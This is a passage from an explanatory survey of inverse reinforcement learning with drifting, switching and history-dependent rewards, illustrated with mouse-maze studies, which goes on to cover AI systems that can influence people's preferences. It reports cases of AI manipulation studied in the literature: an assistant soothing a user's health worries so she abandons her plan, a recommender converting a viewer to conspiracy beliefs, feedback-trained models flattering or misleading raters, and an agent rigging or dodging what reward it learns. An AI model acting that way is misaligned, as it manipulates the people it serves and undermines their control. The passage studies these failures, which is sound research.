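The observer's step size stays constant, so its point keeps responding to new gradients and can follow a reward that jumps from time to time. Krishnamurthy's tracking analysis compares the rate of these jumps with the observer's step size. If the jumps are much rarer than the observer's adjustments, the point has time to settle after each one. If they are much more frequent, the point can respond only to an average of the rewards. If the two rates are similar, the point's movement converges to a random process that switches whenever the reward does, so the visiting frequencies mix several rewards. The observer would then have to work out when each switch happened.

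## Rewards that change or switch over time

A learner behaves differently from day to day because it knows more, even if its goal stays the same. Its goal can also change. For example, a thirsty mouse in a maze runs to the water, drinks, and then heads for home. A single fixed reward can only blend the goals of reaching water and getting home.

Three kinds of model can describe this mouse better. In a smooth drift model, water gradually becomes less rewarding and home becomes more rewarding. In a switching model, the mouse switches abruptly between two rewards, called intentions, one for seeking water and one for going home. In a history-dependent model, one rule applies all night but takes the past into account, for example by making water valuable only if the mouse hasn't just drunk.

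### Why a changing reward is more ambiguous

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe the ambiguity for rewards that can change at every step. If a maximum-entropy demonstrator follows the policy πₜ at step t, the rewards that explain its behaviour are exactly those of the form

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + cₜ(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) cₜ₊₁(s′)

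where cₜ can be any function of the state (apart from being zero at the end). This is shaping again, but the shaping can now differ from one step to the next. On a 5-by-5 grid, ordinary shaping leaves 25 numbers free. Over 50 steps, this version leaves 1,250.

In the earlier bridge example, let c be 5 at the bridge at step 5 and 0 otherwise. Any action the cyclist takes at the bridge at step 5 now earns 5 more, and taking any street that leads there at step 4 earns 4.5 less. She rides as before, but her reward seems to change at step 4, again at step 5, and back at step 6. Apparent changes in what someone wants can therefore come entirely from the choice of reward function used to explain their behavior. Drift models narrow this choice by assuming that the reward changes slowly or always combines the same few components.

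When rewards switch, the observer also doesn't know which intention produced which action. A model with as many intentions as actions could explain each action by a separate intention that rewards exactly that action. Each intention's reward also has its own shaping ambiguity, and only part of the record gives evidence about that intention. Switching models therefore allow only a few intentions, and most also assume that switches are rare or predictable.

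If the reward can depend on the entire past, no situation ever recurs, and a rule that rewards the demonstrator for whatever it did next fits any record of behavior. Even looking back one step turns a maze with 127 places into 16,129 possible pairs of current and previous places. History-dependent models therefore use a short window of the past or a small memory that keeps a few facts.

### Sorting journeys and blending maps

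The mildest way to relax the fixed-reward assumption is to let the reward differ between journeys but keep it fixed within each one. Babes and colleagues took this approach in 2011. As Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues explain in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), such methods alternate between grouping journeys by intention and inferring a reward for each group. They can separate a cyclist's commutes from her Sunday rides, but they can't handle a ride whose goal changes partway through, such as one to the shop and then home.

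Dynamic IRL lets the reward change during a journey. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward as a weighted sum of goal maps:

rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each map uₖ gives every place a fixed number, and the weight αₖ,ₜ sets how much that map counts at step t. Each weight follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a small random change. With 127 places, 20 steps and two maps, the observer has to estimate 294 numbers instead of 2,540. The algorithm alternates between improving the maps with the weights fixed and improving the weights with the maps fixed.

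Ashwood and colleagues applied the method to recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021, which later studies also used. Two groups of 10 mice had moved freely through a dark labyrinth with 127 nodes for seven hours. One group was short of water and could drink at a port at the end of one branch, at most once every 90 seconds. The other group had enough water and no port. For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues found a "water" map and a "home" map. The weight on water started high and fell, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding. For the other group, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which made many places attractive but not the entrance. The method predicted held-out trips much better than two methods with a fixed reward.

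The method recovers the total reward at each moment more reliably than the separate maps, so the maps' names are less certain than they seem. With suitable weights, a "water plus home" map and a "water minus home" map give the same total reward as a water map and a home map. If both maps' weights are equally free to vary, the method penalizes the two pairs equally.

The smooth decline in the weight on water is also open to doubt. The method fits one set of weights to all the trips, so Ashwood and colleagues first had to select about 200 trips with a similar course. If every mouse switched abruptly but at a slightly different moment, the shared weights would still change smoothly. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends blending to policies, which it builds from recurring patterns of movement whose weights change over time. The reward weights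 can then be calculated from the policy, but the paper validates this step only in discrete environments.

### Switching intentions and the expectation-maximisation step

Zhu and colleagues introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL), which assumes that the demonstrator has a small number of intentions and follows a Boltzmann policy for whichever one is active. Switches between intentions follow a Markov chain, so the probability of moving to another intention depends only on the current one.

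To infer each intention's reward, the observer needs to know which actions belong to that intention, but it can't assign the actions without knowing the rewards. Expectation-maximisation solves this circular problem by starting from a guess and alternating between assigning the actions and inferring the rewards.

Suppose the observer thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a mouse is seeking water and a 0.3 chance that it is going home. At a junction, the mouse turns towards the entrance. Under the current reward estimates, a mouse seeking water would turn this way with probability 0.2, and a mouse going home with probability 0.9. The expectation step combines these numbers using Bayes' rule.

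| | Water | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of this turn | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Responsibility (product divided by 0.41) | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The maximisation step then fits each intention's reward, counting this turn as 0.34 of an observation for water and 0.66 for home. Suppose the only other visit to this junction ended in a turn towards the water, for which home had a responsibility of 0.2. The home intention then has 0.66 of a turn towards the entrance and 0.2 of a turn towards the water, so its best-fitting policy takes the entrance turn 77% of the time. With β = 1, the value of that turn must be ln(0.66/0.2), or about 1.2, higher than the value of the other. The observer recalculates the responsibilities with the new rewards and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. If each step is exact, no round makes the fit worse, but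 the process can stop at a solution that is only locally best, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

In HIQL, the prior weights come from the Markov chain. If the mouse switches intention with probability 0.1 at each step, the weight on water at the next step is 0.9 × 0.34 + 0.1 × 0.66, or about 0.37. Later moves also affect the estimate of earlier intentions, so if the mouse then walks all the way home, the observer becomes more certain that it was already going home at the junction.

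Zhu and colleagues found that HIQL predicted the mice's behavior in the labyrinth better than dynamic IRL, and that its advantage grew as they added intentions. They concluded that intentions change in steps. Their simulated test supports this less clearly, because HIQL beat dynamic IRL even when both had only one intention. Part of its advantage in that test therefore came from how it solves for the reward, not from switching.

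They also studied nine mice that had to choose between two water spouts, only one of which worked at a time. With three intentions, HIQL divided the behavior into periods of exploiting the working spout (86% correct choices), "disengaged" periods (64% correct), and "exploration" periods (56% correct). During exploration, the mice tended to switch sides whether or not they had just received water.

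### Switches that depend on place and history

In a plain Markov chain, the probability of switching intentions depends only on the current intention, so a mouse seeking water is as likely to stop before it reaches the water port as when it's there. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SWIRL, in which the probability of a switch also depends on the animal's current place, and each intention's reward can depend on recent places as well as the present one.

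In a simulated grid where an agent could collect water just once per visit, Ke and colleagues recovered the rewards accurately only when their model included both changes. They then divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each, compared with about 20 steps in the earlier extracts. SWIRL, which was not given the location of the port or the entrance, found three intentions that Ke and colleagues interpreted as water, home and exploration. Visits to the port usually came near the end of a water segment. In the exploration intention, the reward on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.7 for reaching the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. These values fit the 90-second wait before the port gives more water.

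SWIRL's window has to stay short because each extra step of history multiplies the number of situations. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, replace both the window and the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network. Their method, PRISM, reads the trajectory one step at a time, keeps a running summary of it, and outputs a weight fₖ for each intention k. The responsibility has the same form as in the example:

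responsibility of k = fₖ πₖ(a | s) / Σ fⱼ πⱼ(a | s)

Sheng and colleagues prove that the maximisation step splits exactly into separate problems, one for the network and one for each reward.

The first test of PRISM used a simulated agent that becomes frustrated. The agent heads for a goal in a grid, and a hidden counter c goes up by one whenever it hits a barrier. Its probability of switching intentions is then 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9, and the counter returns to zero after a switch. The agent switches with probability 15% at the first barrier and 30% at the second, which a memoryless chain can't represent. PRISM predicted the agent's moves best, with HIQL close behind. PRISM's error in the value of states was 5.60 for the intention to give up and 2.40 for the original goal, compared with 6.12 and 2.51 for HIQL. A method with a single fixed reward had a lower error for the original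 goal, at 2.06, but a higher one for giving up, at 6.74.

On the 238 mouse trajectories, PRISM found the same three intentions as SWIRL. Its held-out log-likelihood was −0.65 per move, against −0.73 for SWIRL, so PRISM typically assigned a probability of about 52% to the moves the mice made, and SWIRL about 48%. But Sheng and colleagues compared PRISM only with the version of SWIRL that looks back one step, and Ke and colleagues had found that longer windows predict better.

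A more serious problem is that PRISM's network receives the current action as well as the current place, so the model's prediction may depend on the very move it is supposed to predict. Suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and the model has one intention that goes left 90% of the time and another that goes right 90% of the time. Without knowing the turn, the model should give each direction a probability of 50%. If the network receives the turn as input, it can put all its weight on the matching intention, and the model then gives the correct turn a probability of 90%. SWIRL's score uses only earlier steps to weight the intentions. If PRISM's score uses the network's weights directly, as its formula implies, this difference may explain part of the gap between the two models' scores. In the labyrinth, penalties on abrupt changes in the weights limited the effect, but Sheng and colleagues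 used no such penalties in their other experiments.

One of those experiments used BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Sheng and colleagues turned the camera images into 2,048 states and the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases, which the researchers identified from the images as approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. The boundaries were consistent across objects and settings. The method is promising for dividing up recordings, though a phase such as carrying may be only one step of a single plan to move the object.

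### Choosing the number of intentions

A researcher usually has to set the number of intentions in advance. With PRISM, held-out prediction keeps improving as intentions are added, so it is a poor guide to how many to use.

| Number of intentions | Mice, held-out log-likelihood per move | Robot arm, held-out log-likelihood per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
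| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

Sheng and colleagues chose three intentions for the mice because the task had two obvious events, drinking and going home, and because SWIRL's main results also used three. They chose four for the robot arm because more intentions produced segments too short to interpret. Ke and colleagues chose three because a fourth intention mostly split exploration into two similar parts.

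Zhu and colleagues used a formal rule for the mice, the Bayesian information criterion, which selects the model with the lowest value of

(number of adjustable numbers) × ln(number of moves) − 2 × (total log-likelihood)

It selected two intentions, "thirsty" and "tired", but the number selected depends on how much data there is. If each intention needs one number for each of 127 nodes and 4 actions, an extra intention must improve the log-likelihood by about 0.5 per move when there are 4,000 moves, roughly the size of the earlier extracts. With the 119,000 moves in the longer trajectories, an improvement of 0.025 per move is enough. A result such as "three intentions" therefore describes a useful level of detail for a given dataset, not the number of drives a mouse has.

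### Does better prediction reveal real goals?

Better prediction on held-out data is good evidence that behaviour changes over time in a structured way, but much weaker evidence about the rewards, because for any policy there is some reward that explains it. A model with no rewards, only a table of action probabilities for each intention, could predict just as well.

Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL with a model of this kind, using recordings of mice wandering an empty arena. Software divided the recordings into short behaviours such as grooming and sniffing, and the observer treated the current behaviour as the state and the next one as the action. SWIRL predicted the mice's behaviour better, and they concluded that learning rewards helps. But in this set-up, SWIRL's simplest version can represent exactly the same patterns of behaviour as the model without rewards, so its advantage probably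 comes from how Ke and colleagues fitted the models.

Changing the animals' needs provides a better test. If the inferred rewards reflect real motives, only the thirsty mice should have a water-seeking reward, and Dynamic IRL and HIQL both found this. For the mice in the empty arena, the inferred rewards can also be compared with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that carries signals related to reward. The correlations between dopamine and the rewards of SWIRL's five intentions were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of around 0.3 on the same recordings without any switching. The two studies prepared the data differently, but their results don't clearly show that switching brings the inferred rewards closer to dopamine.

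Behaviour can also change for reasons other than a change in reward. Dynamic IRL has no separate β, so a mouse that wants water as much as before but chooses more carelessly will look like one that wants everything less. HIQL's "disengaged" mice may have kept the same goal and paid less attention. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies at every step, and the observer has to assume that the planner stays the same while the reward changes.

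Dynamic IRL, HIQL, SWIRL and PRISM also assume that the demonstrator plans at each moment as if its current reward will last forever, like the naive walker who doesn't foresee that she will want a donut. A mouse that expects to want to go home soon might avoid the far end of the maze while exploring, and an observer using these models would conclude that it dislikes the far end. Shehab and colleagues instead assume that the demonstrator knows all of its future rewards in advance. Real animals are presumably somewhere in between.

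More recently, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, fitted switching rewards to the behaviour of mice hunting crickets, and gradually changing rewards to that of mice learning a labyrinth with cues. Their models also generated long stretches of behaviour that reproduced key features of the animals' performance, which is harder than predicting one move at a time because small errors accumulate. In the labyrinth, though, mice becoming more skilled at pursuing a fixed reward could show some of the same changes in behaviour.

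### Finding the switches first

The switching methods estimate rewards and switching times together, and can settle on a poor combination. Shehab and colleagues give an exact algorithm for the case where the demonstrator's policy is known at every step. It finds the explanation with the fewest changes of reward. The algorithm finds the longest stretch at the end of the record that a single reward can explain, marks a switch where that stretch begins, and repeats the search on the earlier steps.

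Taking the longest stretch each time is safe because no other explanation reaches further back with the same number of rewards. The reward chosen for a later stretch doesn't restrict the earlier rewards, because shaping can adjust an earlier reward to fit whatever values follow it.

The guarantee requires the exact policy, which takes an enormous amount of data to estimate. Shehab and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with 50 steps and five switches. In the table, an agreement of 1 means the algorithm found the correct segments, and 0 is the average score for random segments.

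| Trajectories | Agreement with the true segments | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.39 | 1.1 |

With less data, the algorithm finds too few switches, because a simpler explanation still fits. It needs so many trajectories because it estimates a separate policy for every square at every step, and all the trajectories have to switch at the same times. The mouse study had 238 trajectories, and nothing made the mice switch at the same times. SWIRL and PRISM can work with so few trajectories because they assume that a small set of intentions recurs.

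Shehab and colleagues also consider rewards that combine a few unknown features, as in dynamic IRL but without the random walk. If each step's reward is a column in a table, using few features means the table has low rank, so every column is a weighted sum of a few basic ones. Minimising the rank is very hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, a standard substitute that a solver can handle efficiently.

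Shehab and colleagues then tested whether the inferred rewards still worked in a new environment, since accurate prediction in the old one doesn't guarantee this. After inferring rewards in an open grid, they blocked some of the paths, worked out the best policy for each reward, and measured how well it predicted a demonstrator with the true reward. The new method scored −1.252, almost the same as the true reward's −1.250. Dynamic IRL scored −1.355 and a fixed reward −1.324, both worse than the −1.285 from reusing the demonstrator's old policy without inferring a reward. The rewards were inferred from the demonstrator's exact policy, so the test doesn't show how well they would transfer if data were scarce.

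The rest of the problem is much easier if the switching times are known. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, apply Ng and Russell's method to each segment separately. That method is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere if it is applied to a whole record with conflicting goals. Their version requires the behaviour to be optimal only within a segment, and only among the states that the demonstrator visited in that segment. They treat any action that would lead out of those states as having no effect. Each segment gives a convex problem, so the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, and the result doesn't depend on a starting guess. In their example, a snake chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid, and the reward moves to a random square each time the snake reaches it. They gave the method the times of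 these moves. In practice, the times would have to come from another method, such as HIQL, and would include any errors it makes.

### One rule with a memory

A reward function can depend on history without changing over time. In an example from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024), an agent has to bring coffee to an office. Reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has already picked up the coffee, so a reward based only on location can't describe the task.

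A reward machine can describe this with a small memory, which consists of a few internal states. Each event moves the machine from one state to another and gives a reward, which may be zero. For the delivery, the reward machine starts in "no coffee" and moves to "has coffee" when the agent reaches the coffee machine. Reaching the office then gives a reward of 1 and moves the reward machine to "done". If the observer treats the agent's location and the reward machine's state as one combined state, the reward depends only on that state, and the ordinary Bellman equations apply.

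Topper and colleagues infer the whole machine from behaviour. They use the Boltzmann model and a prior that favours simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the state unchanged. The number of possible machines grows very fast, and there are already about 10 million with three internal states, three kinds of event and two possible rewards. Averaging the machines would make no sense, although Ramachandran and Amir recommend averaging for ordinary rewards, so Topper and colleagues look for the most probable machine by simulated annealing. The search starts from a random machine and repeatedly proposes a modified one. It always accepts a better machine and sometimes accepts a worse one, but less often over time. Changing one entry at a time left the search stuck, so the early proposals change many entries at once.

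In three small gridworlds, an agent trained on the inferred machine did at least as well as the noisy demonstrator. In the coffee task, it averaged 0.68, compared with the demonstrator's 0.55. In a version where strong coffee earned 2 and weak coffee earned 1, it averaged 2.0, compared with the demonstrator's 1.37. The observer was given the number of internal states, the possible rewards and which events mattered. Someone studying an animal or a person would have to guess all three.

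A switching model would probably describe the delivery with two intentions, one that rewards reaching the coffee machine and another that rewards reaching the office. In the reward machine, fetching coffee earns no reward itself and matters only because the delivery requires it. The two descriptions could fit the same journeys equally well, but they would lead to different behaviour if the office closed. An agent that had learned the reward machine would have no reason to fetch coffee, while one that had learned the two intentions would still go to the coffee machine.

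## Preferences that the observer can influence

Most of the methods described so far assume that the observer does not affect the demonstrator's reward, even if that reward drifts or switches. A mouse, for example, gets thirsty whether or not anyone is watching. This assumption can fail once the observer acts on its inferences. If a video app wrongly infers that a viewer likes conspiracy theories and recommends them, the viewer may develop that taste, and their next clicks will then confirm the inference.

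Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by holding her to her plan. Alice ends up truly satisfied with her diet, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she gave the instruction.

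### Steering what one is supposed to learn

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied systems that learn a reward while pursuing it. In their main example, a child picks a career by asking one parent and adopting the answer. Banking earns a reward of 10 and medicine only 1, because success in banking comes more easily. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the reward by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward.

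Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the system's behaviour can change which reward it learns on average. They prove that any riggable process can produce a sure loss like the child's if its rewards are suitably relabelled. Riggability can also lead a system to avoid learning. In one gridworld, an agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", so it asked neither, which left its reward formally undecided, and went for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 under the reward its parents would have named.

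Their remedy is to make the reward depend on something the system can't change, such as the instructions people would have written if they had never switched it on. The drawback is that people must settle a great deal in advance, because a learning process they can modify while the system runs is almost certainly riggable.

### Dynamic-reward MDPs

Carroll and colleagues describe the person as well as the system's environment. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a set Θ of reward parameters to an ordinary MDP. Each parameter θ stands for a cognitive state, meaning everything about the person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule

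T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state and the next reward parameter after the system takes action a. Every θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which also covers events that happen while the person has a different θ. Earlier and later selves can therefore value the same event differently. In one of the paper's examples, Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist.

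A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every θ the person could reach. The system influences the person if its policy makes θ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person, even as a side effect.

### One viewer, three recommendations

Suppose a video app chooses one kind of programme and shows it to a viewer for two weeks. Without the app, she would watch documentaries, which don't change her tastes. A week of comedy turns her into a comedy fan, and a week of conspiracy videos turns her into a believer. The table shows how she would rate a week of each kind of programme with her original tastes, as a comedy fan, and as a believer.

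| Self | Documentaries | Comedy | Conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 6 | 4 | −5 |
| Comedy fan | 3 | 9 | −5 |
| Believer | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The app can add up the viewer's ratings of the two weeks according to her preferences at the start, during each week, or at the end.

| Choice | Initial reward | Current reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
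| Comedy | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Conspiracy videos | −5 − 5 = −10 | −5 + 10 = 5 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

The app recommends documentaries if it maximizes the initial reward, comedy if it maximizes the current reward, and conspiracy videos if it maximizes the final reward. It has every number in both tables, so these differences don't come from poor inference.

### Eight notions of alignment

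Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue in a DR-MDP.

| Objective | Whose reward judges each step | Choice for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Documentaries |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer selects | Depends on the self |
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Comedy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Conspiracy videos |
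| Myopic reward | The person at that step, with no planning ahead | Documentaries |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at that step without the system | Documentaries |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how θ develops | Documentaries |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could reach | Documentaries |

Documentaries do well here because the viewer starts with harmless tastes and would watch them anyway. The same objectives give worse results in other cases.

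Initial reward and privileged reward both rely on one fixed self. Standard inverse reinforcement learning roughly amounts to initial reward if the observer infers a reward from demonstrations and then maximises it. Changing the person then can't change the reward being maximised. But if the viewer is already a believer when the app infers her reward, the app will keep her believing and will win her back if she starts to doubt. Inferring the reward again later may not help, since she may express the same preference.

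Maximising a fixed reward can also turn someone into a person who no longer shares it. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he was living it. Maximising his initial reward means urging him into poetry and keeping him there, even though his later self would rate each step at −10. Privileged reward lets the designer choose a better self whose reward to maximise, such as one with more information or without the biases that Evans and colleagues modelled. This works if the designer knows which self is the right one.

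Real-time, final and myopic reward all evaluate outcomes using preferences that the system may have influenced. Real-time reward can favour influence that lowers reward at first but raises it later. The viewer loses 5 points of reward in the first week of conspiracy videos and gains 10 in each later week, so the videos give more total reward than comedy in any plan longer than ten weeks. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for deterministic settings with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, real-time reward favours influence once the plan is long enough.

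Real-time reward can even recommend an action that the person would reject both before and after being influenced. Suppose a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while their influenced self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but over ten steps constant inaction yields 50, while influencing the person until the last step yields 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185.

Final reward allows the system even more freedom because it gives no weight to the objections of earlier selves. Carroll and colleagues compare it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it, so a response can score higher by flattering or misleading them.

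Myopic reward removes the incentive to persuade users gradually, but not the incentive to use clickbait, which attracts attention now and reduces trust later. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. For example, a recommender may choose one video at a time, each time picking the one it predicts will lead to the longest session. If it is retrained regularly and its predictions are accurate, it converges to the same behaviour as a system that plans the whole session in advance.

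Two objectives refer to the person as they would have been without the system, much like Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual instructions. Natural shifts reward lets people change at their own pace, but it doesn't help the poet, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change to the natural course of θ, which makes inaction the only acceptable policy in most of the paper's examples. A tutor or therapist, whose purpose is to change people, could do very little under this constraint.

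ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every reachable reward, and no other such policy may be better for one self without being worse for another. These conditions can permit influence. In the paper's example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every possible Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the system may encourage either career. But if even one self prefers inaction to a policy, ParetoUD rules that policy out. The initial viewer slightly prefers documentaries, so the app can't show her comedy, however much she would come to love it. The other seven objectives can all leave some self worse off than if the system had never existed.

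### Why better inference doesn't settle the question

The objectives conflict even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows all the reward functions and how they change. They also give two cases that no amount of behavioural data could distinguish. The first is Bob and the conspiracy theories. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates a nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she is energised. The two problems are mathematically identical, but many people would side with Bob's initial self and Diana's later one. Any rule based only on the mathematical description must treat the two cases alike, so it will go against one of these judgements.

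One reply is that the description omits relevant differences, such as that the conspiracy videos deceive Bob while Diana's nudge is honest. This is a good reply, and a richer model could include that difference, but someone would still have to decide that deception disqualifies a preference and tiredness doesn't.

Another reply is to make θ part of the state and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary MDP can represent any objective over trajectories if the state is expanded to record the whole history. But the designer must choose the objective before building that MDP. For example, scoring each step by the current θ means choosing the real-time reward objective.

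*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) traces the difficulty to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", which Armstrong and Mindermann also invoked. In one of its examples, an assistant builds emotional rapport with its users, who then approve actions they would otherwise have refused, so the record contains their consent every time. Separating a reward from a planner already requires normative assumptions, and a changing reward requires another about which of a person's goals has authority.

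Spizzirri argues that the danger lies in specifications that stop updating, and favours ones that people keep revising. A fixed reward can lock someone into old preferences, but Armstrong and colleagues' result implies that a reward open to revision gives the system a reason to steer the revisions. Spizzirri treats whether an open approach can succeed as an empirical question.

### Objections and later proposals

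A defender of real-time reward can accept that Bob should be converted. If the ratings are accurate, he gains more as a believer than he loses during the conversion, so converting him is an improvement. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires the ratings of different selves to share a scale, which reward learning doesn't guarantee. The selves could also exaggerate their ratings strategically. The initial Bob could raise his objection until it outweighed the later gains, the believer could raise his rating in return, and this could continue forever. The defender might say that the exaggerated reports are at fault, not the method of adding them up, but would then need a way to measure satisfaction that doesn't depend on reports.

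The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed taking a weighted average across a person's selves. In a simple version for the viewer, the initial reward gets weight w and the final reward gets 1 − w. Conspiracy videos have the highest average if w is below 0.1, comedy if w is between 0.1 and 0.6, and documentaries if w is above 0.6. The result therefore depends on the weights, which can't be determined from the viewer's behaviour.

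It is also fair to object that teachers, doctors and friends change people's preferences all the time without a theory of whose reward counts. Carroll and colleagues agree, and suggest aiming for acceptable trade-offs even if no objective is correct. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this view. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being under five constraints:

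- It must not stir up too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and long-term values.
- The person, looking back at the end, must not reject what happened.
- Their preferences must not move too far or too fast from a baseline.
- The factual beliefs behind those preferences must not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

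For the viewer, looking back is no protection against conspiracy videos, because the believer is glad to have watched them. The constraint on factual beliefs does rule them out. Comedy damages no beliefs, so its fate depends mainly on the limit on change, which Kanwal and Tran write as

Σ d(E[θₜ under the system], E[θₜ under the baseline]) ≤ B

where E is the average, d is a distance and B is the permitted total. Because the formula compares averages, it misses some influence. A system that is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes may leave the average where it was and use up none of B.

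Kanwal and Tran sketch a framework rather than a finished algorithm, and they acknowledge that their constraints are one possible set. The distance, the limits and the baseline all involve normative choices. For example, inaction is a poor baseline if a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For a teaching system, the right comparison might be a human tutor.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies the same concern to whole societies. It notes that personalisation doesn't remove the concern, because a personalised assistant still targets the user's currently inferred preferences.

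*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral preferences changed over time and asks which preferences an AI system should follow. It suggests that a later decision should count if it reflects a better-formed preference, but perhaps not if the person had stopped considering all the information. Methods that detect switches in behaviour can show when a preference changed, but an observer also needs to know what caused the change to judge whether it was legitimate. The cause may be the observer's own earlier actions.

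## Computing costs compared with the standard method

Each assumption the observer drops leaves more explanations to test. Testing one usually means computing how a demonstrator with a given reward would behave, which requires solving the Bellman equation. A useful way to compare the relaxed methods with the standard one is therefore to multiply the number of solves by the computation each one requires.

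### The price of one Bellman solve

Value iteration solves the Bellman equations by applying them repeatedly. For every state and action, each sweep averages over all possible next states. According to Rawat and Rust, a sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |S| states and |A| actions. For the mouse labyrinth, with 127 places and 4 actions, that is 4 × 127² = 64,516 multiplications.

The number of sweeps depends on the discount factor γ, because each sweep is guaranteed only to reduce the error to γ times its previous value. At γ = 0.97, the value Sheng and colleagues used for the labyrinth, reducing the error a thousandfold takes 227 sweeps, or about 15 million multiplications. At γ = 0.99, it takes 688 sweeps.

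Policy iteration needs only a few rounds. Each round computes the exact value of the current policy by solving |S| linear equations, then switches to the best action in each state. Solving the equations takes on the order of |S|³ operations, about 2 million for the labyrinth. Five rounds would take about 10 million operations, slightly fewer than value iteration takes at γ = 0.97 and far fewer than it takes at γ = 0.99.

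Standard methods repeat this computation for every candidate reward and also work out how often each new policy visits each state. If the outer loop tries 200 rewards, the labyrinth takes about 3 billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

Doubling the number of states requires four times as much computation for a sweep and eight times as much for an exact evaluation. If six continuous quantities describe a robot arm and the observer rounds each to ten levels, there are a million states and a sweep takes a trillion multiplications per action. Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 proof by Chow and Tsitsiklis that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case. With two continuous state variables and one continuous action, halving the permitted error multiplies the proof's lower limit on computation by 32.

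### Ways to avoid repeated solves

Some methods avoid most of this computation. In the earlier choice between A and B, a closed-form method calculates the answer directly, ln 3, which the standard algorithm approached in small steps. In a longer problem, the logarithms give the differences in value between the actions in each state. If the observer also knows the reward of one action in each state, it can find all the other rewards by solving linear equations, without a search.

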